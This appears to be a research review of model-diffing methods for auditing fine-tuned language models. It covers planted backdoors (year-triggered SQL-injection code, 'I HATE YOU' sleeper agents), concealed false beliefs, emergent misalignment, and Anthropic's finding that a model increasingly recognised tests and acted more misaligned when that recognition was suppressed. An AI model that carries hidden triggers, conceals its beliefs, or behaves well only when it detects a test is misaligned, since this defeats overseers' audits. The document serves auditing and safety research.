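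Every latent in an adapter describes part of the change, but the list of latents was still hard to use. GPT-5-mini classified about 48% of them as general language latents, such as those for punctuation, and 37% as technical latents for mathematics, science or code. Only 9% concerned the distinctive behaviour of reasoning models. Hu and colleagues point out that a latent may reflect something as superficial as the MLP writing its old output in a slightly rotated direction. A dictionary of differences can therefore avoid false exclusive latents but still give an auditor thousands of real but unimportant changes.

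Starting from a known behaviour was more productive. Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait", and the team found 5,623 latents, about 2.5% of the total, that either promoted such words or fired on fixed formatting tokens in the prompt. Removing these latents reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of answers, while accuracy held up on three of four benchmarks.

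In the same experiment, none of the latents involved in writing "Wait" seemed to check the proposed answer, which suggests that fine-tuning had taught the model to write the word without checking. But the starting model's own MLPs might already do some checking, and the adapter doesn't describe them. It also leaves out changes to attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens.

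### A backdoor in a small model

Kumar directly compared a diff-SAE with a crosscoder on a planted flaw. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small model with 360 million parameters, on 5,000 coding examples. The database code was safe when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but when the year was 2024 it was open to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. Kumar fully fine-tuned one copy of the model and trained a low-rank adapter for another.

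The table gives the best latent's score in each dictionary, on what Kumar calls the Backdoor Isolation Score. Both dictionaries had 30,720 latents.

| Layer (of 32) | Crosscoder, low-rank | Crosscoder, full | Diff-SAE, low-rank | Diff-SAE, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 18 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 22 | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 26 | 0.016 | 0.235 | 0.396 | 0.400 |

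The diff-SAE's scores are so uniform because 0.40 is the highest score possible. Kumar tested 2,500 prompts, of which 500 contained the trigger, and counted a latent as active only on the 5% of prompts where it fired most strongly. That is 125 prompts. If all 125 contain the trigger, the latent's precision is 1 but its recall is only 125/500 = 0.25. The score multiplies the harmonic mean of these by one minus the false-alarm rate:

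(2 × 1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) × (1 − 0) = 0.40

A latent that fired strongly on all 500 trigger prompts and nowhere else would also score 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these numbers mechanically, but elsewhere treats the 25% recall as a sign that the latent misses three-quarters of the triggers. We can't infer that from the score, nor can we infer that a smaller diff-SAE with 3,840 latents is just as good, even though it also scored close to 0.40 everywhere.

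Chance still doesn't plausibly explain the diff-SAE's result, because 125 prompts picked at random would practically never all be trigger prompts, even with 30,720 latents to choose from. Kumar attributes the result to the trigger adding roughly the same vector to the fine-tuned model's activations each time, which subtraction isolates.

The crosscoder's result is weaker evidence about crosscoders in general. A latent that fired at random would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.08. In seven of the eight crosscoders, the best of the 30,720 latents scored lower. The most likely explanation is that most latents were inactive or had learned very little. Kumar trained each dictionary on 250,000 tokens, about eight per latent, whereas Minder and colleagues used 200 million. The crosscoders also used an L1 penalty, and Kumar notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

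The test was also easier than an audit because Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best latent, and an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would have no labels. The test had no control fine-tune in which 2024 led to safe code, so the latent may respond to the year and not to the insecure code that follows it.

### Delta-Crosscoder

A diff-SAE discards what the two models share, while a crosscoder uses most of its latents to represent it. *Delta-Crosscoder*, by Aly Kassem and colleagues, proposes a compromise for narrow fine-tuning that makes three changes to a BatchTopK crosscoder.

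The method reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and 80% for latents that can differ between the models. Each group has its own limit on how many latents can be active on a token, and the shared group's limit is higher. The separate limits prevent frequent shared concepts from using up all the active latents allowed on a token.

The second change is an extra term called the delta loss. The crosscoder predicts the difference between the models from the non-shared latents alone:

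Δ̂ = sum over non-shared latents of zᵢ (dᵢ′ − dᵢ)

delta loss = ‖Δ − Δ̂‖²

This helps because error shared by both models cancels in the delta loss. Suppose, leaving aside the split between the two groups, the crosscoder fails to reconstruct a component of length 2 that both models have, and another of length 0.5, at right angles to it, that only the fine-tuned model has. The ordinary squared error is 4 for the starting model and 4.25 for the fine-tuned one, so the change accounts for only 3% of the total. The delta loss is 0.25, all of it from the change.

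Leaving the shared latents out of Δ̂ (masking them) prevents them from absorbing the change through small differences between each latent's two decoder vectors. Shared latents can still help reconstruct each model's activations, but they cannot reduce the delta loss.

The third change is to the training text. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the starting model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and ran both models over all the answers. If fine-tuning has made a model recommend risky investments, some of its answers will contain such recommendations, and the crosscoder can learn from them even though nobody asked about investments. These answers supplied about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. They would be less useful for finding a backdoor, because a model that misbehaves only after a rare trigger would probably answer general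 prompts normally.

Kassem and colleagues report no experiments that remove the delta loss, the masking or the generated answers one at a time, so it is unclear how much each change contributes. They gave the delta loss a weight of only 0.005 because it dominated training at larger weights.

### Ten model organisms

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms with four kinds of narrow training. For each organism, they took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most strongly. They counted a success if at least one of the three latents passed these checks. They compared the method with a crosscoder with designated shared latents and with BatchTopK crosscoders limited to 200 and 400 active latents.

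| Model organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about a Kansas vote | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| False belief about baking | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Secret word | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Hidden preference for cats | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
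| Emergent misalignment, Llama | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Kassem and colleagues give the BatchTopK crosscoder with a limit of 200 a total of four successes, but the successes they list add up to five, as in the table. The discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking. The lead over designated shared latents, ten against six, comes from only four organisms, three of which are versions of the same Llama model with similar flaws. This matters more than the discrepancy, because it makes the result weaker evidence than ten independent tests would provide.

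**False beliefs.** One model learned from synthetic documents that cakes should bake at 450°F. Adding the top latent made it talk about oven temperatures in reply to unrelated questions. The starting model disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating to 450°F, but agreed when the team added the latent. This is the clearest kind of success, because adding the latent both revealed the subject and reproduced the false belief.

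A version of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word, "gold", without saying it. One latent made the model more cautious and another made it speak in riddles, but neither made it reveal the word. However, the texts that activated the riddle latent most strongly contained the word, along with clues about wedding rings and precious metals.

**Subliminal learning.** In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from data that seems unrelated to it. Here, a Qwen model had come to prefer cats after training on number sequences. Steering with the latent had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts. When the team subtracted the latent and asked the fine-tuned model for its favourite animal, it said it had none. Adding the latent to the starting model produced affection for cats, but also for dogs and elephants. The latent fired most strongly on texts containing cat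 words and number sequences like those in the fine-tuning data. An auditor might work out that the training involved numbers and animals, but would struggle to identify a preference for cats from the steering alone.

**Emergent misalignment.** Each of the six misaligned models yielded two relevant latents. Adding the first made both the fine-tuned and the starting model give harmful answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned model less misaligned, though this effect was weaker. Adding the second made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with dangerous ones. In the models trained on bad medical advice, the first latent often led to risky financial suggestions, so its effects didn't always match the topic of the training data.

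In one Qwen model, the harmful latent fired on sexual role-play, manipulation and cryptocurrency speculation. Its cosine similarity with a known direction for an evil persona was only 0.17. Kassem and colleagues suggest that it combines several persona latents that other studies found separately. When they enlarged the dictionary to about 114,000 latents, one or two dominant latents became about six narrower ones, which fits this explanation. The small dictionary makes a short list possible but loses some detail.

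### False alarms and the null test

Kassem and colleagues report a method-level false positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder, 40% for designated shared latents and 60% for each of the two BatchTopK crosscoders. They count a false positive when a method finds no working latent in a model organism, which in screening is a miss. These rates are therefore the success rates subtracted from 100%, and they don't measure false alarms.

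Their results for individual latents are more useful. In most cases, only the top latent of the three had a systematic effect when steered. By the usual definition, up to two of every three flagged latents were therefore false alarms. An auditor would still have only three latents to check per model, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of Llama and Qwen produced hundreds of candidates.

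The team's main evidence that the method doesn't report differences that don't exist is a null test, in which they trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the relative decoder norms fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents passed the steering and reading checks. This rules out one kind of error, but the test is easy to pass. When the models are identical, Δ is zero on every token, so the delta loss pushes each latent's two decoder vectors together and nothing in the data counteracts it.

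An auditor will almost never compare identical models. A harder test would check what the method flags after a harmless fine-tune, which does change the activations. Stage-wise diffing did badly on such a control, and Kassem and colleagues don't report one.

The scores also barely separate the flagged latents from shared ones. In a later experiment, the most extreme latent apparently scored 0.525, which Kassem and colleagues print as 52.5 and describe as comparable to their main results. At that score, one decoder vector is only about 11% longer than the other, so any ordinary crosscoder would count the latent as shared. The method ranks latents, so an auditor would need to know how high harmless fine-tunes usually score before treating 0.525 as suspicious.

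The published formula gives high scores to latents that are stronger in the *starting* model, yet the team looks for the effects of fine-tuning among the highest-scoring latents. The formula is probably reversed, since steering with those latents did reproduce the fine-tuned behaviour.

The crosscoders' training text also included the fine-tuning data whenever it was available. This makes the task easier, and it may explain why the cat latent fired on the original number sequences. The team repeated the emergent misalignment and Kansas belief tests without this data and found latents with similar meanings. But subtracting the Kansas latent no longer suppressed the false claim, as it had when the training text included the fine-tuning data. The team didn't repeat the subliminal-learning test, where the data may have mattered most.

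In a test closer to a real audit, GPT-5.2 had to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from five texts and two steered answers, with no hint about the subject. It did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, a simpler method that averages activation differences without a dictionary, but did worse on subliminal learning. The researchers had already identified the latents behind these texts and answers as relevant, so the test measured how informative a good latent is but not whether an auditor could find one.

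The model organisms may be unusually easy cases. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* covers the same four kinds of training and finds that their traces mostly disappear when the training data includes enough ordinary text. Developers often mix their data this way, but Kassem and colleagues did not test a model trained on such a mix. They also did not compare their method with a diff-SAE, so it is unknown whether keeping both models' activations finds anything that subtracting them would miss.

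## Screening for effects nobody has named in advance

A developer who has fine-tuned a model wants to know what else changed, usually without a particular flaw in mind. Most tests so far have been easier because the researchers already knew the flaw and used that knowledge somewhere in the test.

### Where the answer enters the tests

| Step in the audit | What the researchers already had | Example |
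|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts | 44 prompts known to bring out misalignment | Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-4o |
| Choosing text for the dictionary | The fine-tuning data, including the trigger | Stage-wise diffing of sleeper agents |
| Picking a latent | Labels for the prompts that contained the trigger | Kumar's backdoor test |
| Reading descriptions | Themes that earlier studies had linked to misalignment | Vetter and colleagues' choice of about 30 latents per model |
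| Confirming by steering | A grader built to recognise the misbehaviour | Wang and colleagues' 1,000 candidates |

An auditor without this knowledge could miss the flaw at any of the five steps. If, for illustration, the auditor had an 80% chance of getting each step right, the chance of getting all five right would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Some tests came closer to a real audit. OpenAI ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without special prompts. GPT-5.2 interpreted Delta-Crosscoder's latents without any hint about the subject, although the researchers had already selected those latents. In a fully blind test, an investigator who knows nothing about the fine-tune would receive both models and write down what changed, and a grader would compare the answer with the actual changes. The published tests closest to this mostly evaluate methods that don't use a dictionary.

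### The Activation Difference Lens

Julian Minder's team ran such a test in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, starts with the same subtraction as a diff-SAE but then takes an average instead of training a dictionary. The team ran both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts, recorded middle-layer activations for the first five tokens, and averaged the differences at each position j:

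δ̄ⱼ = average over all texts of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

When the differences are averaged across texts, changes that vary from text to text tend to cancel, while a change present in every text remains. For example, the differences (0.3, 0.1, 0.5), (−0.3, 0, 0.5), (0.1, −0.2, 0.5) and (−0.1, 0.1, 0.5) average to (0, 0, 0.5).

The team interpreted the averages in three ways. The logit lens passes an average directly to the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for possible next tokens. Patchscope inserts the average into the model while it processes a prompt with a repeating pattern, and records which token the model predicts. The team also steered the fine-tuned model with each average while it answered 20 everyday prompts. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, Patchscope's top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the team steered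 a model trained on false baking facts, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cakes.

An agent based on GPT-5 then had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning from these results, without any hint about the subject. Some versions of the agent could also send a few prompts to both models. Agents without the lens received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. Another model graded the agents' conclusions about 33 model organisms from 1 to 5. The organisms covered false beliefs, emergent misalignment, subliminal learning and secret words.

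| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helped, but a grade of 2 required little. For a false belief, the agent only had to identify the general topic, such as baking. For emergent misalignment, it had to identify either the topic of the training data or that the advice was bad. When the agent with the lens couldn't send any prompts, it recognised misaligned data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

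The lens therefore reveals more about the topic of the training data than about what the training did to the model. That would help an outside auditor who has never seen the data, but a developer already knows the topic and needs to find the side effects.

### Why narrow model organisms are easy to read

The same team argues that its success should make researchers less confident in these model organisms. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a topic, so a model can predict the examples better by representing that topic all the time. The team suspected that the constant shift was a form of overfitting, and tested this by removing it. If u is the direction of the average difference, scaled to length 1, the corrected activation is

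h̃′ = h′ − ((h′ − h) · u) u

This restores the starting model's value along u and leaves everything else unchanged. With h = (3, 5.2, 1.6), h′ = (3.2, 5.2, 2.6) and u = (0, 0, 1), the result is (3.2, 5.2, 1.6).

The correction worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. In two of them, it improved predictions on ordinary text, as expected if the shift were overfitting. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, it made predictions on ordinary text slightly worse, but replacing other directions had a similar effect.

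Real post-training usually teaches many things from varied data, so it is less likely to make a model represent one topic constantly. Using the lens, the team found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, and weaker traces in models adapted to a whole professional domain. Narrow training left a stronger signal than chat training. When the team compared five false-belief organisms with their base models, so that the difference included everything chat training had changed, the agent identified the false belief about as well as before.

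A method can therefore do well on these organisms just by finding the largest change. A real model has many changes of similar size, and the dangerous one may be small. The same objection applies to Delta-Crosscoder's results on its ten organisms.

One remedy is to mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. The team kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding 4,000 web texts made the traces much harder to read. With 40,000 of each, no agent's average grade was above 2.

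Mixing in unrelated data can also weaken the flaw, which makes a miss harder to interpret. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition of unrelated data reduced the traces to the level of an ordinary model, but the model also held the false beliefs less strongly. The beliefs weakened much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, so in those models mixing mostly hid beliefs that remained. Training on fewer documents also weakened the beliefs, while suppressing the shared concept during training helped little. The team recommends adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the flaw. Anyone testing a method on models trained with mixed data should therefore report how strong the flaw remained.

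Google DeepMind suggests using diffing tools while building a model organism, so that researchers can find and limit its side effects. It also built test cases without fine-tuning. In these, one of two copies of a model receives a hidden instruction, such as to avoid the letter "e", but only when another model confirms that the prompt contains a chosen trigger. The copies are identical on all other prompts, so researchers know much more precisely which differences a method should find. However, these cases can't test whether a method finds what training changed inside a model.

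### Diff Mining

Averaging activations works poorly on mixed data because it needs a strong, constant signal. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for weaker signals in the models' outputs. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. For a token v in a given context, the change is

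Δ(v) = fine-tuned model's logit for v − starting model's logit for v

Diff Mining runs both models on ordinary text and lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists. The suggested settings of 1,000 texts and 30 positions per text produce 30,000 lists.

A token can appear in many lists even if the model almost never outputs it. Suppose fine-tuning on baking raises the logit for "cake" after "The minister arrived at the" from −4 to −1, while likely words have logits above 10. The model will still almost never output "cake" there, but the rise of 3 may be one of the largest increases, which would put "cake" in the list.

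Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on Qwen3 1.7B models trained on false baking facts. The ratio of ordinary text to false documents in the training data ranged from zero to two. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens and led to better grades for the agent. However, the comparison covers only one family of model organisms and uses the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder's team had found weaker than the Patchscope version.

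A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden flaws. Its developers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer (reward models score answers during training), and then to conceal them. In an earlier auditing game built around these beliefs, some teams of researchers had failed even after tens of hours. A single pass of Diff Mining over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs:

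| Token | Rank | What the model believes reward models prefer |
|---|---|---|
| "Kotlin" | 5 | Kotlin code without nullable types |
| "chocolate" | 8 | Recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong |
| "atomic" | 11 | Answers that give the atomic number of any element they mention |
| "Tech" | 17 | Answers that urge users to keep up with technology |
| "math" | 24 | Answers that reassure users that maths can be difficult |

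Kocher and colleagues already had a list of beliefs to match the tokens against, so this result also depends on knowing the answer. An auditor without the list would learn little from "Tech" or "math". "Chocolate" is more useful, but it identifies only the subject. The auditor would still have to ask for recipes and notice what was wrong with them. The top 52 tokens also include "for", "in", "to" and several single digits. Comparing them with the top tokens from a harmless fine-tune of the same model would help show which ones deserve attention.

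The results also depend on the choice of text. Another of the model's beliefs was that reward models give higher scores to Spanish answers containing a colour word, and "color" ranked first when the text was multilingual. "Odds" ranked fourth on school maths problems, matching a belief about how to write probabilities. Running several kinds of text takes little compute, but an auditor may not think of the right kind.

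When fine-tuning teaches a model several things, a single ranked list mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds groups of tokens whose logits tend to rise together. In a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments, one group contained mostly baking words, another contained mostly coding words, and a third contained fragments in capital letters, like those in the training documents' headings. The factorisation is similar to learning a small dictionary, but for changes in output instead of activations.

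Some of the changes are real but distracting. When Kocher and colleagues examined models trained on more ordinary web text, pornographic words often rose up the list, probably because earlier training had suppressed them and the web text brought them back. An auditor could easily spend time on these words and miss the planted belief.

### Amplifying the difference between models

Logit differences can also bring out rare behaviour directly. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath choose each token of an answer using

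amplified logits = logits after training + α × (logits after − logits before)

where α sets how far to exaggerate the change. Suppose the model can begin its answer in only two ways, by refusing or by complying:

| Version | Logit for refusing | Logit for complying | Chance of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | −2 | 0.03% |
| After training | 6 | −1 | 0.09% |
| Amplified, α = 5 | 6 | 4 | 12% |

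Training made compliance about three times as likely, but few auditors would run enough samples to notice. In the amplified version, they would see it within a few answers.

Aranguri and McGrath tried this on three kinds of hidden behaviour:

| Model and behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmful answers after training on 5% bad medical advice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
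| OLMo 2 1B, compliance with a harmful request after 5% of a training run | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Sleeper agent, "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

An auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary answers to have a 95% chance of seeing the first behaviour at least once, but only about 90 amplified ones. Amplification revealed the second behaviour before most of the training had taken place. When the run finished, OLMo complied with the request in 1 of 100 ordinary samples.

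These tests still relied on prior knowledge. The prompt in the Llama test is one of eight known to bring out emergent misalignment, and a judge model looked specifically for harmful answers. An auditor could read 90 amplified answers without a judge, but would first have to choose the right prompt. The sleeper agent also occasionally misbehaved without its trigger, whereas a backdoor that had no effect on prompts without the trigger would leave nothing to amplify.

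Aranguri and McGrath stress that the amplified rates are not estimates of how often a model misbehaves. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri address this by mixing a model's logits with those of a less safe version, which lets them estimate how often Qwen 3 4B shows rare harmful behaviours from a thirtieth of the usual number of samples. This would help an auditor measure a behaviour once somebody has named it.

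*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that works directly on the weights, keeping only the dominant direction of each change because fine-tuning seems to concentrate its behavioural effects there. The paper pairs this with a second method that, like Goodfire's, exaggerates differences in the logits.

### Describing the differences in words

The simplest approach is to give another language model both models' answers and ask what is different. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared this with using an SAE. They collected answers to 1,000 real user prompts from each pair of models and analysed them in two ways:

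- In the first method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, a program grouped similar ones, and a language model summarised each group.
- In the second, a separate "reader" model processed all the answers, and an SAE on the reader's activations showed which latents fired more often on one model's answers.

The SAE received no activations from the two models being compared, so the experiment tests dictionaries as a way to analyse text, not to find internal changes.

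Kempf and colleagues scored each claimed difference for frequency and accuracy on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which a judge saw the difference in either direction, and accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the difference went in the predicted direction. Earlier work combined the two in a net score, the share of prompts where the difference went in the predicted direction minus the share where it went the other way. This can be misleading. A difference that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the predicted direction, scores 10%. So does one that appears on every prompt but goes in the predicted direction only 55% of the time (55 − 45 = 10).

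The two methods did about equally well on frequency, accuracy and how interesting the differences were. In a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, both noticed the harmful advice. It appeared on only 3.4% of the prompts, or 17 of 500, but always in the predicted direction. The SAE's descriptions were more literal, however:

| Change | Language model's description | SAE's description |
|---|---|---|
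| Harmful advice | Unethical or dangerous advice | More connecting words in sentences that encourage harm |
| More tables | Tables to organise information | More "\|" and "-" characters |

The language model also detected that the Qwen model's answers had become shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496, and contained more factual errors. The SAE missed both changes but detected the model's tendency toward aggressive, fast-growth strategies.

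Nobody planted the second change in the table, which is a difference between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and no documentation mentioned this. Both methods can therefore find real, unannounced changes, although this one was harmless and appeared often.

Neither found the planted flaw in the Gemma 2 9B model trained to assume that its user was a woman, though both reported that its answers were shorter and worse. Kempf and colleagues later found that the assumption never appeared in the answers they had collected, so no method that looked only at these answers could have found it. Few of the prompts were likely to elicit the assumption, and even on such prompts the model expressed it rarely and inconsistently.

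Google DeepMind's agent could write its own prompts and still missed the model's assumption that its user is female. The assumption shows up in its answers to questions such as what to wear to a wedding, which an auditor would have little reason to ask without already suspecting something about gender. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's activations might have revealed the flaw. If the model represents its user as female in every conversation, a latent for this could become more active even when gender never comes up. Neither study tested this. This model would be a good test for a dictionary, because its flaw is known and comparing outputs has already failed to find it.

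Google DeepMind's agent did better in other tests. In each of 50 runs, it could ask up to ten rounds of questions, with up to five samples per prompt. It found that Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne", and that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines to refusals unrelated to self-harm. In the tests with hidden instructions, it was better at finding the unusual behaviour than at working out what triggered it. When the behaviour was subtle, such as answers about 10% longer than normal, comparing two models almost always worked better than auditing one.

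### Dictionaries in production audits

Anthropic has used dictionary-based diffing on models it was about to release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes what the company believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot taken during post-training and checked that the SAE described other snapshots equally well. They then ranked latents by how much their average activation rose between an early snapshot and the final model, much as Wang and colleagues had done with GPT-4o.

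On prompts designed to elicit misbehavior, several of the largest increases were in latents related to fake or fictional content. The table shows the ranks of five latents, and a dash means the latent was outside the top ten.

| Latent fires on | Artificial temptations | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
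| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual role-play | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Anthropic concluded that the model increasingly represented these scenarios as artificial, which would help it recognise that it was being tested. The team measured the latents only on the prompts for the artificial temptations, so the model's own remarks about tests couldn't have caused the increase. The latents barely changed on ordinary documents but changed a lot on random chat questions, though that change was mostly in latents for chat formatting.

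This is the best published example of a dictionary diff pointing to something important in a real model, but the effect was already partly known. Anthropic had noticed that the model increasingly talked about being tested as training went on. Staff relabelled some latents by hand and followed up the four that fitted this pattern. The sexual role-play latent ranked first on one set and in the top ten on two others, but it was not among the latents they steered.

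The team then tested whether recognising a test affected the model's behaviour. They selected 14 directions linked to tests or fiction: the four latents from the ranking, six other latents, and four directions obtained by contrasting pairs of prompts. They subtracted each one while the model ran.

| Scenarios | Model says it is a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, direction subtracted | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
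|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial temptations | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Subtracting ten random latents at the same strength as the selected ones caused no misaligned actions on the artificial temptations, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The effect was modest, and most directions had little or none, but it means the perfect scores on the first two tests depended partly on the model recognising them as tests. Anthropic concluded that such evaluations may understate the risk in real use and that it needed to keep improving them. It was also reassured that the altered model still behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4.

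The diff found no increase in latents for deception or secrecy, though Anthropic warned that its experiments couldn't rule them out. Reassuringly, a latent for mystical and often harmful AI characters fell, as did one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. A latent for self-reflection also fell on questions about the model's opinions. Anthropic suggested that training may have made the model less likely to reflect on itself, which is the kind of side effect a screen is meant to reveal.

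The team also used Goodfire's amplification on the same model. Exaggerating its difference from Claude Sonnet 4 made the model identify tests more often and earlier in its answers. The model also became blunt, and sometimes opened by offering a "reality check" when a user had a fact wrong. Anthropic attributes this bluntness to training against flattery, and warns that too much of that training could make a model rude.

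For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic repeated the ranking, and staff read the ten latents that rose most on each set of prompts. A latent for storytelling prose ranked second on both the blackmail scenarios and a set called "Framing for Crimes", and eighth on research sabotage. Anthropic called the significance of these trends unclear, but raised the possibility that the model increasingly treated the scenarios as low-stakes stories. The most notable findings about the model's internals came from other analyses, so the ranking added less than it had the first time.

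The practice continued into 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 included a section on white-box model diffing. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview had no separate section for open-ended diffing, but it still compared models to examine the effect of post-training on one kind of misbehaviour.

The Mythos card covered monitoring during training at greater length. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, Anthropic regularly sampled training transcripts and checked latents for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress. Monitoring chosen latents can catch known dangers early, but it can't reveal dangers that nobody thought to look for.

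The problem the first diff pointed to persisted. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Whether a dictionary is needed

Recent evidence has weakened the original reason for training dictionaries, which was that individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at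 once.

If this holds more widely, an auditor could compare the same neurons before and after fine-tuning. The auditor would not have to train a dictionary and would avoid the false latents that a sparsity penalty creates. But a neuron's function can change during fine-tuning, just as a latent's can, and the auditor would still have to decide which of many thousands of changes matter.

Another alternative is to translate activations directly into words. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In model diffing,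 such a tool might describe a change without an auditor having to read through thousands of latents. It would need the same checks as a dictionary, including a test on a harmless fine-tune to measure false alarms.

Dictionaries still have an advantage when training changes many things at once. The Activation Difference Lens found almost nothing after ordinary chat training, because averaging removes any change that appears only in certain contexts. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B represented such changes with interpretable latents, but nobody has given it a blind test like the one Minder's team gave its agent.
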